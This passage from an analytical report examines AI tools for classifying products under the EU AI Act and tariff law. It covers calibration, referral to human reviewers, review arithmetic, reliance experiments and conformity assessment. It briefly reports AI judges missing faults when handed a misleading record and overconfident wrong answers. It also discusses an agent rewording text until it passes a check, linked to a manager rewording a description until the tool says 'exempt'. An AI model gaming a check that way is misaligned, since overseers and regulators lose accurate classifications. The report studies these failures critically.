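| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 | 1,843 |
| Accept only if both models agree | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 953 |
| A flawless reviewer checks everything | 0 | about 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

In the euro example, k is 100. At that ratio and this accuracy, having a person check every answer would be cheaper. A classification tool needs far better accuracy, or at least a reliable way to identify its safest cases, before the 99% rule saves much work.

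Disagreement between models can also reveal boundary cases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes sending a case to a person when specialised AI judges disagree about it, instead of averaging their scores. Agreement is weaker evidence, since in the example that Demir prints, all six language models chose the same wrong statement.

### When 99% does not mean 99%

The cost rule assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated, so that about 99% of proposals with 99% confidence are right. Suppose only 90% of them are. Among 1,000 such proposals, the company expects ten errors, costing €500,000, but gets 100, costing €5 million. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost €500,000. If the scores are too low, the company wastes money by paying €500 each to check proposals that were almost certainly right.

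The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Jev's error in Demir's test was 0.056. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model, after training on Jev's probabilities, reached 0.025. That is a good result, but the average gap is still 2.5 percentage points, and the cost rule depends on a single point between 99% and 100%.

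A company can check its threshold by auditing a random sample of the proposals that scored above it. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of about 300 would contain no errors only 5% of the time, so a clean sample is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. A provider with too few systems to sample has to review them all. The result no longer holds once the vendor changes the model or the prompt. Demir cites a study in which the calibration of decision models changed with the wording of the question.

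Good calibration doesn't solve the problem of missing facts either. Afane and colleagues point out that calibration concerns how sure a model should be given the information it has, and that whether this information is enough is a question to answer first. A tool that is right 99% of the time on complete descriptions may be just as confident about one that omits the profiling feature. It should therefore check each description against the list of required facts first and apply the confidence threshold only to cases that pass.

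### Two systems that refer cases to people

*Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) presents a triage system for contract clauses. A small language model scores how well a clause shows that a rule is met. Clauses with high scores count as compliant, those with low scores as non-compliant, and those in between go to a person. Atri chose the two cutoffs on validation data so that the system decided as many clauses as possible while getting no more than 2% of them wrong.

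| Version | Decided automatically (validation) | Errors among them (validation) | Decided automatically (test) | Errors among them (test) | Errors with no referrals (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on both classes | about 97% | 0.17% | 98.6% | 1.15% | 0.90% |
| Extra weight on the rare class | 97.4% | 0% | 96.6% | 3.18% | 3.02% |

The 2% limit held on the validation data, but one version exceeded it on the test data. Setting a limit on one batch of cases therefore doesn't guarantee that it will hold on the next.

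Referral did not reduce errors, as Atri acknowledges. Per 10,000 test clauses, the first version sent 140 to a person and made about 113 errors, compared with 90 for the same model without referrals. The system's errors evidently fell outside the middle band.

The error rate is also a poor target here, because only about 0.6% of the clauses were positive. A program that rejected every clause would be wrong about 0.6% of the time, less often than either version, but it would find no positive clauses. The first version found 20% of them and the second found 97.5%, although most of the clauses the second version flagged were false alarms. Likewise, if few of a company's products are high-risk, a tool could meet a 2% error limit by calling every product exempt. The company should set a separate error limit for each class.

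*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent that scores a text from 0 to 1 for compliance with thirteen legal instruments, from the Canadian Charter to the by-laws of Trois-Rivières in Quebec. If the score is 0.80 or lower, a language model rewrites the text up to three times. If the text still fails, the agent drafts a case summary for a human reviewer and marks it high priority when the score is below 0.40.

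The agent correctly classified all 15 test texts, including ten that broke the law. With so few texts, the statistical interval for its accuracy runs from 80% to 100%. The violations were blunt, such as an invented state's embargo on essential medicines. Every non-compliant text scored 0.05 or less and every compliant one at least 0.90, so the test included no borderline cases and doesn't show how the agent handles them. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge this, and they did not test the rewriting or the escalation.

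The escalation rule also responds to a low score, not to doubt, so a non-compliant text that wrongly scores 0.95 never reaches a person. Rewriting until the text passes would be dangerous in a classification tool, because it would automate what the manager in the earlier example did by hand, which was to reword the description of the recruitment software without changing the software.

### Gaps in documentation

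A missing document is easy to notice if the law names it, but a document that says too little is harder to catch. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can spot such shortcomings in documentation required by the AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of invented high-risk systems, and its instructions called for violations in about two thirds of them. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles, such as Article 12 on record-keeping. Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

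The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. They rated one excerpt on credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one consistently strict and the other lenient, and without them alpha rises to 0.786.

Ten models rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median rating, with a rank correlation of 0.856, where 1 means exactly the same order. It was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A model can rank excerpts much as the experts do and still rate them too generously. GPT-4o had the second-highest correlation, 0.842, but its ratings were almost half a point too high on average. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. When Marino and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less generous, but its ratings matched the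 experts' less well on every other measure.

A February 2026 revision still covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. All the excerpts are synthetic, because companies rarely publish such documents. The scores also don't show whether a model can name what is missing, because the comparison covers only the ratings, not the written reasons.

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, tested a system that identifies gaps in a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire. It assigns each problem to a listed type, such as missing acceptance thresholds or logs kept for too short a time. Fixed rules look for telling phrases and compare numbers, for instance a log retention period with the Act's six-month minimum, and a language model handles the unclear answers. One rule treats "N/A" on its own as a gap but accepts it as compliant when the company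 explains that its system uses no demographic data.

The system identified gap types with an F1 score of 0.831, compared with 0.533 for the best simpler method. The test set was small, with 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, and it may overlap with the real questionnaires the developers used to check their list of gap types. The treatment of "N/A" is still worth copying, because a tool that accepts a blank or an unexplained "not applicable" lets the user mark a gap as resolved without supplying the missing information.

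Records can also mislead the checker. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four models pairs of texts and asked them to find faults in keeping documents up to date. From the texts alone, a Gemini model and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 faults, a Claude model caught 17 and Google's small Gemma model caught 13. When the models also received a damaged record presented as authoritative, they caught only 1, 9, 9 and 0 respectively. In almost all the misses, the model reported no problem. A company that gives its tool an incomplete index of product documents may therefore get worse results than one that provides only the documents.

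### Too many flags

Critics of flagging object that it hands the work back to the user. A vendor can flag everything with little effort and later point to the flag when a class turns out to be wrong. The Colorado study shows how easily a tool can flag too much. With one prompting method, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, the model recognised 91% of the incomplete cases once it was told to look for gaps, but then decided only half of the complete ones correctly.

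Some tests even reward it. *Thomson* (2026), which concerns the further training of large models, includes a test in which models must name the facts missing from a legal question. One question describes a goat that injured two farmhands, but omits the state and the goat's owner. The test uses the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

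A model that lists both missing facts and six irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.63. A model that lists only the state has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and scores 0.56. Preferring the first model makes sense if a missed fact could lose the case, but its user must go through eight questions to find the two that matter.

Asking the vendor's engineers what data the duplicate remover stores shifts no work that the tool could have done, because only they know. The objection does hold for questions such as "Does your system profile people?", which require a legal judgement from someone unqualified to make it. The tool should ask for observable facts instead, as a well-worded fixed questionnaire does.

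The better remedy is to flag only what could change the result. *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study of medical questions, notes that few evaluations check whether the missing information could still change the conclusion. A classification tool can check this by running the case once with each possible answer to an open question. If the class and the duties stay the same, the tool should put the question in the audit record and not on the screen. For software that ranks applicants, for example, the dispute over whether Article 6(3) contains a separate test of risk doesn't affect the result, because profiling makes the software high-risk on either reading.

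Asking the questions in the right order also saves work. For the duplicate remover, the tool should ask about profiling first, because a "yes" makes the questions about deletion and the rest of the suite irrelevant. The tool can wrongly skip questions if it misclassifies the case under one of the answers, so an auditor should check a sample of the skipped questions.

A buyer can test whether the tool misses decisive gaps or raises needless ones by giving it a set of complete and incomplete descriptions. Vendors should report both error rates, since a vendor can easily improve one by worsening the other.

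Some flags will still be unanswered at launch. For a system on the Annex III list, the safer default is then to treat it as high-risk until someone answers. That may cost the provider money, but it leaves no duty unmet. If the default were "exempt", a provider could get the lighter class by not replying.

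## Do human reviewers catch the tool's errors?

Even when a tool cites the right paragraph and flags the right gap, the person confirming the classification may overlook both. No published experiment seems to have measured how often people catch wrong classifications under the AI Act, so the evidence comes from similar tasks. The closest is the review of debt cases at a court in Los Angeles.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

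When a company sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, a court can rule for the company without a trial. This is called a default judgment. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's staff are often the only people who check the company's evidence. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented it, such as a claim filed after the legal time limit.

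The task resembles classification because the reviewer decides whether a file of about 55 pages satisfies each provision on a fixed list. The team worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each provision, the model picks out quotations and tables from the file, and ordinary software discards any it cannot find in the original documents. The model then writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with an explanation that cites the remaining passages, and the reviewer can open the highlighted page.

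The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to review 12 cases each, with or without the tool, in at most ten minutes per case. It counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of three research assistants who had labelled every case independently. The first three columns of figures show the share of correct answers.

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool | Time saved with the tool |
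|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Owners of the debt since then | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

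Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were right 88.4% of the time alone and 93.7% with the tool, and they worked 25.9% faster with it. The tool alone was right 92.7% of the time, and the students' one-point lead over it could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from the tool, and the students added little accuracy, if any.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In each group, 32 of the 204 case reviews involved a defect in the date of last payment. The published rates imply that students working alone caught 29 of these defects but also rejected about 42 sound cases, while students with the tool caught 31 and rejected about 23. Only 11 reviews involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Students working alone caught eight of these and students with the tool caught nine, a difference too small to show whether the tool helps reviewers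 catch serious errors.

Worledge and colleagues point out that court staff have far more practice than the students in their study and far less time per case, and that people may become less careful after months of use. They are planning a year-long study with the court. The sample size is also a little puzzling, since 66 students with 12 cases each should have produced 792 reviews, but the comparison uses 408.

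### The Korean customs tool

In *Explainable Product Classification for Customs*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) present a tool they developed with the Korea Customs Service to suggest six-digit tariff codes. According to Zhang and colleagues, it retrieves earlier rulings as explanations. On 925 difficult subheadings, its first three suggestions included the right code 93.9% of the time. After 32 customs experts tried the tool, Lee and colleagues concluded that it can substantially reduce the time and effort of a review.

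Officers liked the tool. One said it "gave suggestions that I could have missed" and another that it "helped me make quick decisions", according to IBS's *Explainable Product Classification Model*, the project's page at a Korean research institute. But officers also work faster if they stop checking, so we can't tell whether the time saved is a benefit without a count of the wrong proposals they rejected. In about one in 16 difficult cases, the right code was not among the three the tool proposed, and an officer in a hurry is less likely to notice that.

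### Four outcomes of a piece of advice

Researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided without the tool to separate good reliance on it from bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues in which the reviewer answers, sees the advice and then answers again.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
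| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

If the first answer already agrees with the advice, the case does not count, because nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the advice. Two ratios summarise the rest:

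relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

A reviewer who always knows when to trust the tool and when to trust their own judgment scores 1 on both measures. A reviewer who accepts every proposal scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and one who never changes their own answer scores the reverse. The two scores together are more informative than the share of proposals that reviewers accept.

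Von Felten's team had 46 people diagnose invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two versions of a tool. The training data for one version contained too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at judging when to follow that version's advice, while the balanced version improved their judgement over time. A compliance tool biased toward one class, such as the Mistral-based system that put most minimal-risk scenarios in the limited tier, could have the same effect.

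### The arithmetic of a review

Three numbers determine whether a review reduces errors. Let e be the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of its correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change. Then

final error rate = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

The first term is the share of proposals that are wrong and stay wrong, and the second is the share that are right until the reviewer changes them. If the tool is wrong 15% of the time, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors but make 2% of its correct proposals wrong, the final error rate is 9.0% + 1.7% = 10.7%. If they catch only 10% of its errors, the rate is 13.5% + 1.7% = 15.2%, slightly worse than the 15% from accepting every proposal without review.

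A review therefore helps only if e × d exceeds (1 − e) × f. The table keeps f at 2%. Its first row uses roughly the rate at which the six-stage Chinese tariff system disagreed with the published labels at six digits.

| Tool's error rate | Final error rate if reviewers catch 10% | If they catch 40% | If they catch 70% | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 33.7% | 22.9% | 12.1% | 3.6% |
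| 15% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 38% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% | impossible |

Needless changes matter more as the tool becomes more accurate. If 1% of its proposals are wrong, a reviewer who corrects every mistake but wrongly changes 2% of the correct proposals would roughly double the number of errors. A company with a very accurate tool should therefore send reviewers only the doubtful cases, and require a second opinion before anyone overrides the rest.

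A noticed error counts towards d only if the reviewer also finds the right class. In the Chinese test, when the first-ranked heading was wrong, the list included the labelled heading for only about two thirds of the products, so a reviewer who chooses only from the list cannot get d above 66%.

The Los Angeles figures also fit the formula. The tool's average error rate was about 7.3%, and with students it was 6.3%. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. Even if they caught only half, they must also have changed roughly 3% of its correct recommendations to wrong ones to end up at 6.3%.

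The reliance ratios help explain d and f. If reviewers would have given the right class themselves for half of the tool's wrong proposals, and their relative self-reliance is 0.8, then d is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If they would have been wrong at first on 10% of the tool's right proposals, and their relative AI reliance is 0.8, then f is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. So a company can raise d by hiring reviewers who know the law better or by making reviewers less easily swayed by the tool. Interface changes mostly affect how easily reviewers are swayed.

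The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so a company should run it separately for each class.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the task was to choose among fixed options, as in classification, the second comparison gave g = −0.27.

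When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI was 73% accurate at each. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

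Experts were about twice as accurate as the best agent at assigning tariff codes to the e-commerce listings tested in 2025, so a broker's confirmation should help a lot for now. An engineer who misreads the AI Act's terms, as several did in the Siemens study, is more like the people reading hotel reviews. Human confirmation may therefore improve the result in one company and worsen it in another, and the expert's advantage will shrink as the tools improve.

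Experiments with generative AI show much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, with small checks by the researchers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

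Both analyses suggest dividing the task between the person and the AI, though the evidence is thin. In almost all the older experiments, the AI made a complete decision and a person then made the same decision again. Only three experiments split the work in advance, and they gave too few results to settle the question. The 2026 analysis found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but it cautions that this comparison doesn't prove cause. In classification, the person could establish what the product does and judge the vague terms, while the tool finds and quotes the provisions. Supporters of fixed rules recommend a similar division.

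*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on scores that predict whether a defendant will offend again. The scores have had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentences, partly because judges often override them. There is little evidence on whether the overrides improve matters, and Green thinks they mostly don't. Reviewers can therefore rely too little on a tool as well as too much, and a company that guards only against over-reliance may end up with a high f.

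### Measures that make reviewers look harder

Designers have proposed several changes to the reviewer's screen and routine, at very different prices.

| Measure | What the reviewer does | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Records a class before the proposal appears | A full classification |
| Required reasons | Writes why the proposal is right or wrong | A few sentences |
| Rival arguments | Reads the case for and against each candidate, with none preselected | Some reading |
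| Quick verification | Compares a quoted provision with a highlighted fact | Little, and often less than without it |
| Blind second reviewer | A colleague classifies without seeing the proposal or the first decision | A second full classification |
| Planted errors | Works through cases that include known wrong proposals, and learns the result | The time spent on those cases |

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of having people judge before they see an AI's suggestion. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to name the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. Three other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupted quick acceptance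 by making people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so when the AI was wrong, people did worse with either kind of design than without AI.

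Forcing did not improve overall accuracy either. People named the right ingredient for 56% of all meals with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing ones. With e at 25% and d rising from 8% to 27%, the formula implies that f rose from roughly 28% to 33%. People seem to have become more suspicious of the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not favor judging first over the other two.

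According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Judging first also uses up most of the time that the tool was meant to save. In a quicker version for the AI Act, the reviewer could record the decisive facts, such as whether the software evaluates people, before seeing the proposal. For rare and important cases, a company can have the tool check the case after a person has decided. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates such a system for US food benefits, in which a language model checks the file after a caseworker has reached a decision, so the person's judgement is independent of the machine's. But the model's flags are also simulated, and the study notes that a reviewer may fail to act on a correct one.

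The evidence for requiring reviewers to give reasons, a popular measure, is weaker than it looks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that over-reliance fell when users had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. It credits this finding to other work, apparently Buçinca's, but none of the three designs Buçinca reported included that requirement.

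Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They had 450 people report illegal posts on a simulated social network by choosing the provision of German criminal law that each post broke and explaining why. One group had no AI, and two had AI advice that was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for another. One of the AI groups saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. People in that group decided faster when the suggestion was right, but their written reasons were no better than those of people without AI, and sometimes worse. Requiring written reasons does not ensure that reviewers think for themselves, because they can paraphrase the tool.

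If a company requires reviewers to give reasons, it should require them for accepting a classification as well as for rejecting one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. A form that asks for an explanation only when the reviewer disagrees makes disagreeing take more effort than agreeing.

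**Rival arguments.** The third group in Sekwenz's experiment saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. When the AI was wrong, these people chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer, particularly when the AI had suggested a neighbouring provision or one that was too broad. The same errors are likely in tariff headings and in the exceptions of Article 6(3). Of the experiments described here, this one is closest to legal classification with known errors, and it supports the advice to show several candidates. The Chinese tariff system shows three, but it ranks and scores them, which may still steer reviewers somewhat towards the top one.

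Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that the person can use it to check the answer. In their example, if an AI answers only that a path through a maze exists, the user has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, the user can check it in a few seconds, so even an AI that is often wrong is useful.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the AI's explanation let people check its answer. In five it did, and in all five people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation mostly listed the features that had influenced the model. People with AI beat both in only three of those, and in those three they did as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the tests, so the split fits their theory but doesn't test it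 independently. *AI Watchdog* reports a similar finding from five studies with 731 participants: explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

The Los Angeles results fit as well, since the tool saved the most time where a reviewer would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone gave no benefit.

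Fok and Weld note that a drawn path proves that a maze has a solution, but a wrong path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a reviewer can verify "high-risk" from one entry in Annex III and one sentence in the product manual, but to verify "not on the list", the reviewer has to go through every entry and every function of the product. So the results a provider would like to see are the hardest to check, and quotations help least with them. For these results, the tool should show the nearest entries it rejected and the fact that ruled out each one.

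None of these experiments measured what a blind second reviewer adds to a tool, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the first review leaves 10.7% of classes wrong, and the second reviewer, working only from the product documents, is right 80% of the time. That rate is plausible for difficult goods, since Canada's Auditor General estimated that importers misclassified 20% of the goods they brought into the country in 2015–16. If the two reviewers err independently, they agree on a wrong class in at most 2.1% of cases. But they disagree on more than a quarter of all cases, which someone then has to settle.

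The reviewers' independence is doubtful, because a misleading product sheet misleads them both. The person who settles the disputes may also favour the machine. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65%. A company can present the two opinions in the same format without naming their origin, though the model's argument may still be more persuasive.

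**Planted errors.** Jones and colleagues also provide the best argument for planted errors. Their participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. This answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who didn't get this feedback failed to learn which model they had, and followed the unreliable one 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

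A person who confirms classifications gets almost no feedback, because a wrong code may come to light years later or never. The tool's apparent confidence can't replace that feedback. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three systems on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Meta AI, which rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average, gave wrong answers with high confidence on 31.7% of the problems. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, did so on 6.7%.

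A company can give reviewers the feedback they lack by slipping proposals it knows to be wrong into the normal queue, telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and removing the errors before anyone files a declaration. The tool's own past mistakes work best, because reviewers learn nothing from obvious errors such as a carpet classified as a live animal. It is uncertain whether the effects of such training last, since the participants in Jones's experiment had only five conversations each and couldn't easily check the answers.

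The exercise also measures d directly, which a rule that only requires review does not. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds this gap in the New York courts. After more than 1,500 cases involving material that AI had invented, lawyers there must review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently, but legal aid programmes have to track their own error rates and judges have to improvise their own tests. Williams calls for shared error measures and maintained test sets.

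A company can estimate d, the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch, by planting errors in the proposals they review. If reviewers catch 16 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 40%, with a margin that runs from about 26% to 55%. If the tool is wrong 15% of the time and reviewers spoil 2% of its correct proposals, review corrects more errors than it adds when d is above 11.3%, so this result is enough to show that review helps. If the tool is wrong only 5% of the time, d must be above 38%, and the company would need more than 2,000 planted errors to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from that. The company also needs an estimate of f, the share of correct proposals that reviewers spoil, which requires an expert outside the team to recheck a sample of the proposals that reviewers changed.

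## What may the tool and its user claim?

Checking reviewers' classifications and correcting their mistakes doesn't entitle a company to claim that its products comply with the law, even if the resulting classifications are nearly always right. A classification determines which requirements apply to a product, while a certification is evidence that the product meets them. For example, recruitment software that scores applicants is high-risk whether or not it keeps the logs that the AI Act requires. If it keeps no logs, the provider may not sell it once the rules apply, even if the provider has classified it correctly.

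### From the class to the CE mark

A claim of compliance requires a conformity assessment as well as a classification. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who performs the assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment or credit scoring | The provider alone, by internal control |
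| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, and otherwise a notified body |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts | Whoever the product law names, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Under internal control, the provider reviews its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against each requirement, and confirms that its design process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation.

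Nobody outside the company therefore has to examine recruitment software before its launch. The software also has no official certificate, because only notified bodies issue certificates under the Act. A vendor that offers an "AI Act certificate" for recruitment software is selling a private document that Article 43 doesn't provide for. Official certificates last at most five years for systems under Annex I and four for those under Annex III, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw them.

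An AI system in a lift is high-risk only if the lift law requires an outside assessment, but a tool cannot infer from this that every such system needs a notified body. Under a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), manufacturers who follow harmonised standards can still assess their own products if the product law allows it. The standards must also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so this option is of little use until the missing standards or common specifications appear. When a system falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III, the amendment requires the provider to follow the product law's procedure. A tool that names the assessment procedure as well as the class has to check both routes before it answers.

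After the assessment, the provider has three more things to do.

1. **Declaration (Article 47).** The provider draws up and signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements. It keeps the declaration for ten years. By drawing it up, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance.
2. **CE marking (Article 48).** The provider affixes the mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally and users can easily reach the mark. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its number follows the mark.
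3. **Registration (Article 49).** For most systems on the Annex III list, the provider registers itself and the system in the EU database before launch. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

The provider of a system that is exempt under Article 6(3) skips the first two steps but not the third. It can't put a CE mark on the system to show compliance with the AI Act, because the mark indicates conformity with requirements that don't apply to the system. The register entry doesn't show official approval either, since it records only the provider's own conclusion.

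A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A tool could help detect such changes, for instance by comparing each new version of the manual with the version on which the declaration was based.

### When an authority disagrees with the class

Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly exempted under Article 6(3). If a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, has sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. A provider who relies on the looser reading of "significant risk of harm" should therefore expect the authority to start from the Commission's reading.

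If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline it sets. The provider must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Complying late may be hard because a provider that believed its system was exempt will have no declaration and no CE mark, and may have designed the software without the logs or human oversight that high-risk systems need.

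Article 80 separately provides for fines if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. It doesn't impose these fines for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time, although the general penalties for breaching a provider's duties may still apply. The audit record is evidence of the provider's motive. It would help the authority if it showed that a manager reworded the description four times until the tool returned "exempt", and it would help the provider if it showed one complete description, an open question and an engineer's answer.

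The authority may use the EU database to choose what to check. Article 80 doesn't cover a provider who decided that its system was not on the Annex III list at all. An authority could still act under the general rules, for example if a high-risk system lacks a CE mark or a declaration, but it would first have to notice a system that is not in the database.

Article 80 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. It can have little effect until the classification rules for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027.

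A wrong document can also lead to a fine by itself, because Article 99(5) penalises giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the July amendment extended this to small mid-caps, the next size up. A small provider with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €200,000, while a group with €2 billion risks up to €20 million.

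An authority can request the Article 6(4) assessment, so a false sentence that a tool drafted and nobody checked could lead to such a fine. The article makes no exception for text written by software. When setting the amount, the authority considers intent, negligence, and the technical and organisational measures the company had in place. A provider has a better case if it can show who checked the draft and against which documents than if it can only name the tool's vendor.

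### Who may name a tariff code

Customs law divides the work differently, because an official body can make the final decision on each shipment. In the United States, the importer must use reasonable care to classify the goods, and customs then decides the final classification, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Recordkeeping Instructions*. Carelessness can delay the goods and lead to penalties. Under the statute that Mondaq quotes, the importer may use an agent only if it has authorised the agent in writing.

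The agency, known as CBP, has no checklist for reasonable care. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Reasonable Care*, a law firm's guide, explains that CBP looks at whether the importer consulted a qualified expert, sought a binding ruling when the code was uncertain, used the published tariff and rulings, and had written procedures. It also looks at whether the importer can prove any of this. An audit record is good proof, but it can also count against the importer. The guide warns against asking for an opinion and then ignoring it. If a tool flagged a missing laboratory report on a fabric and the importer filed the declaration anyway, the record would document the carelessness.

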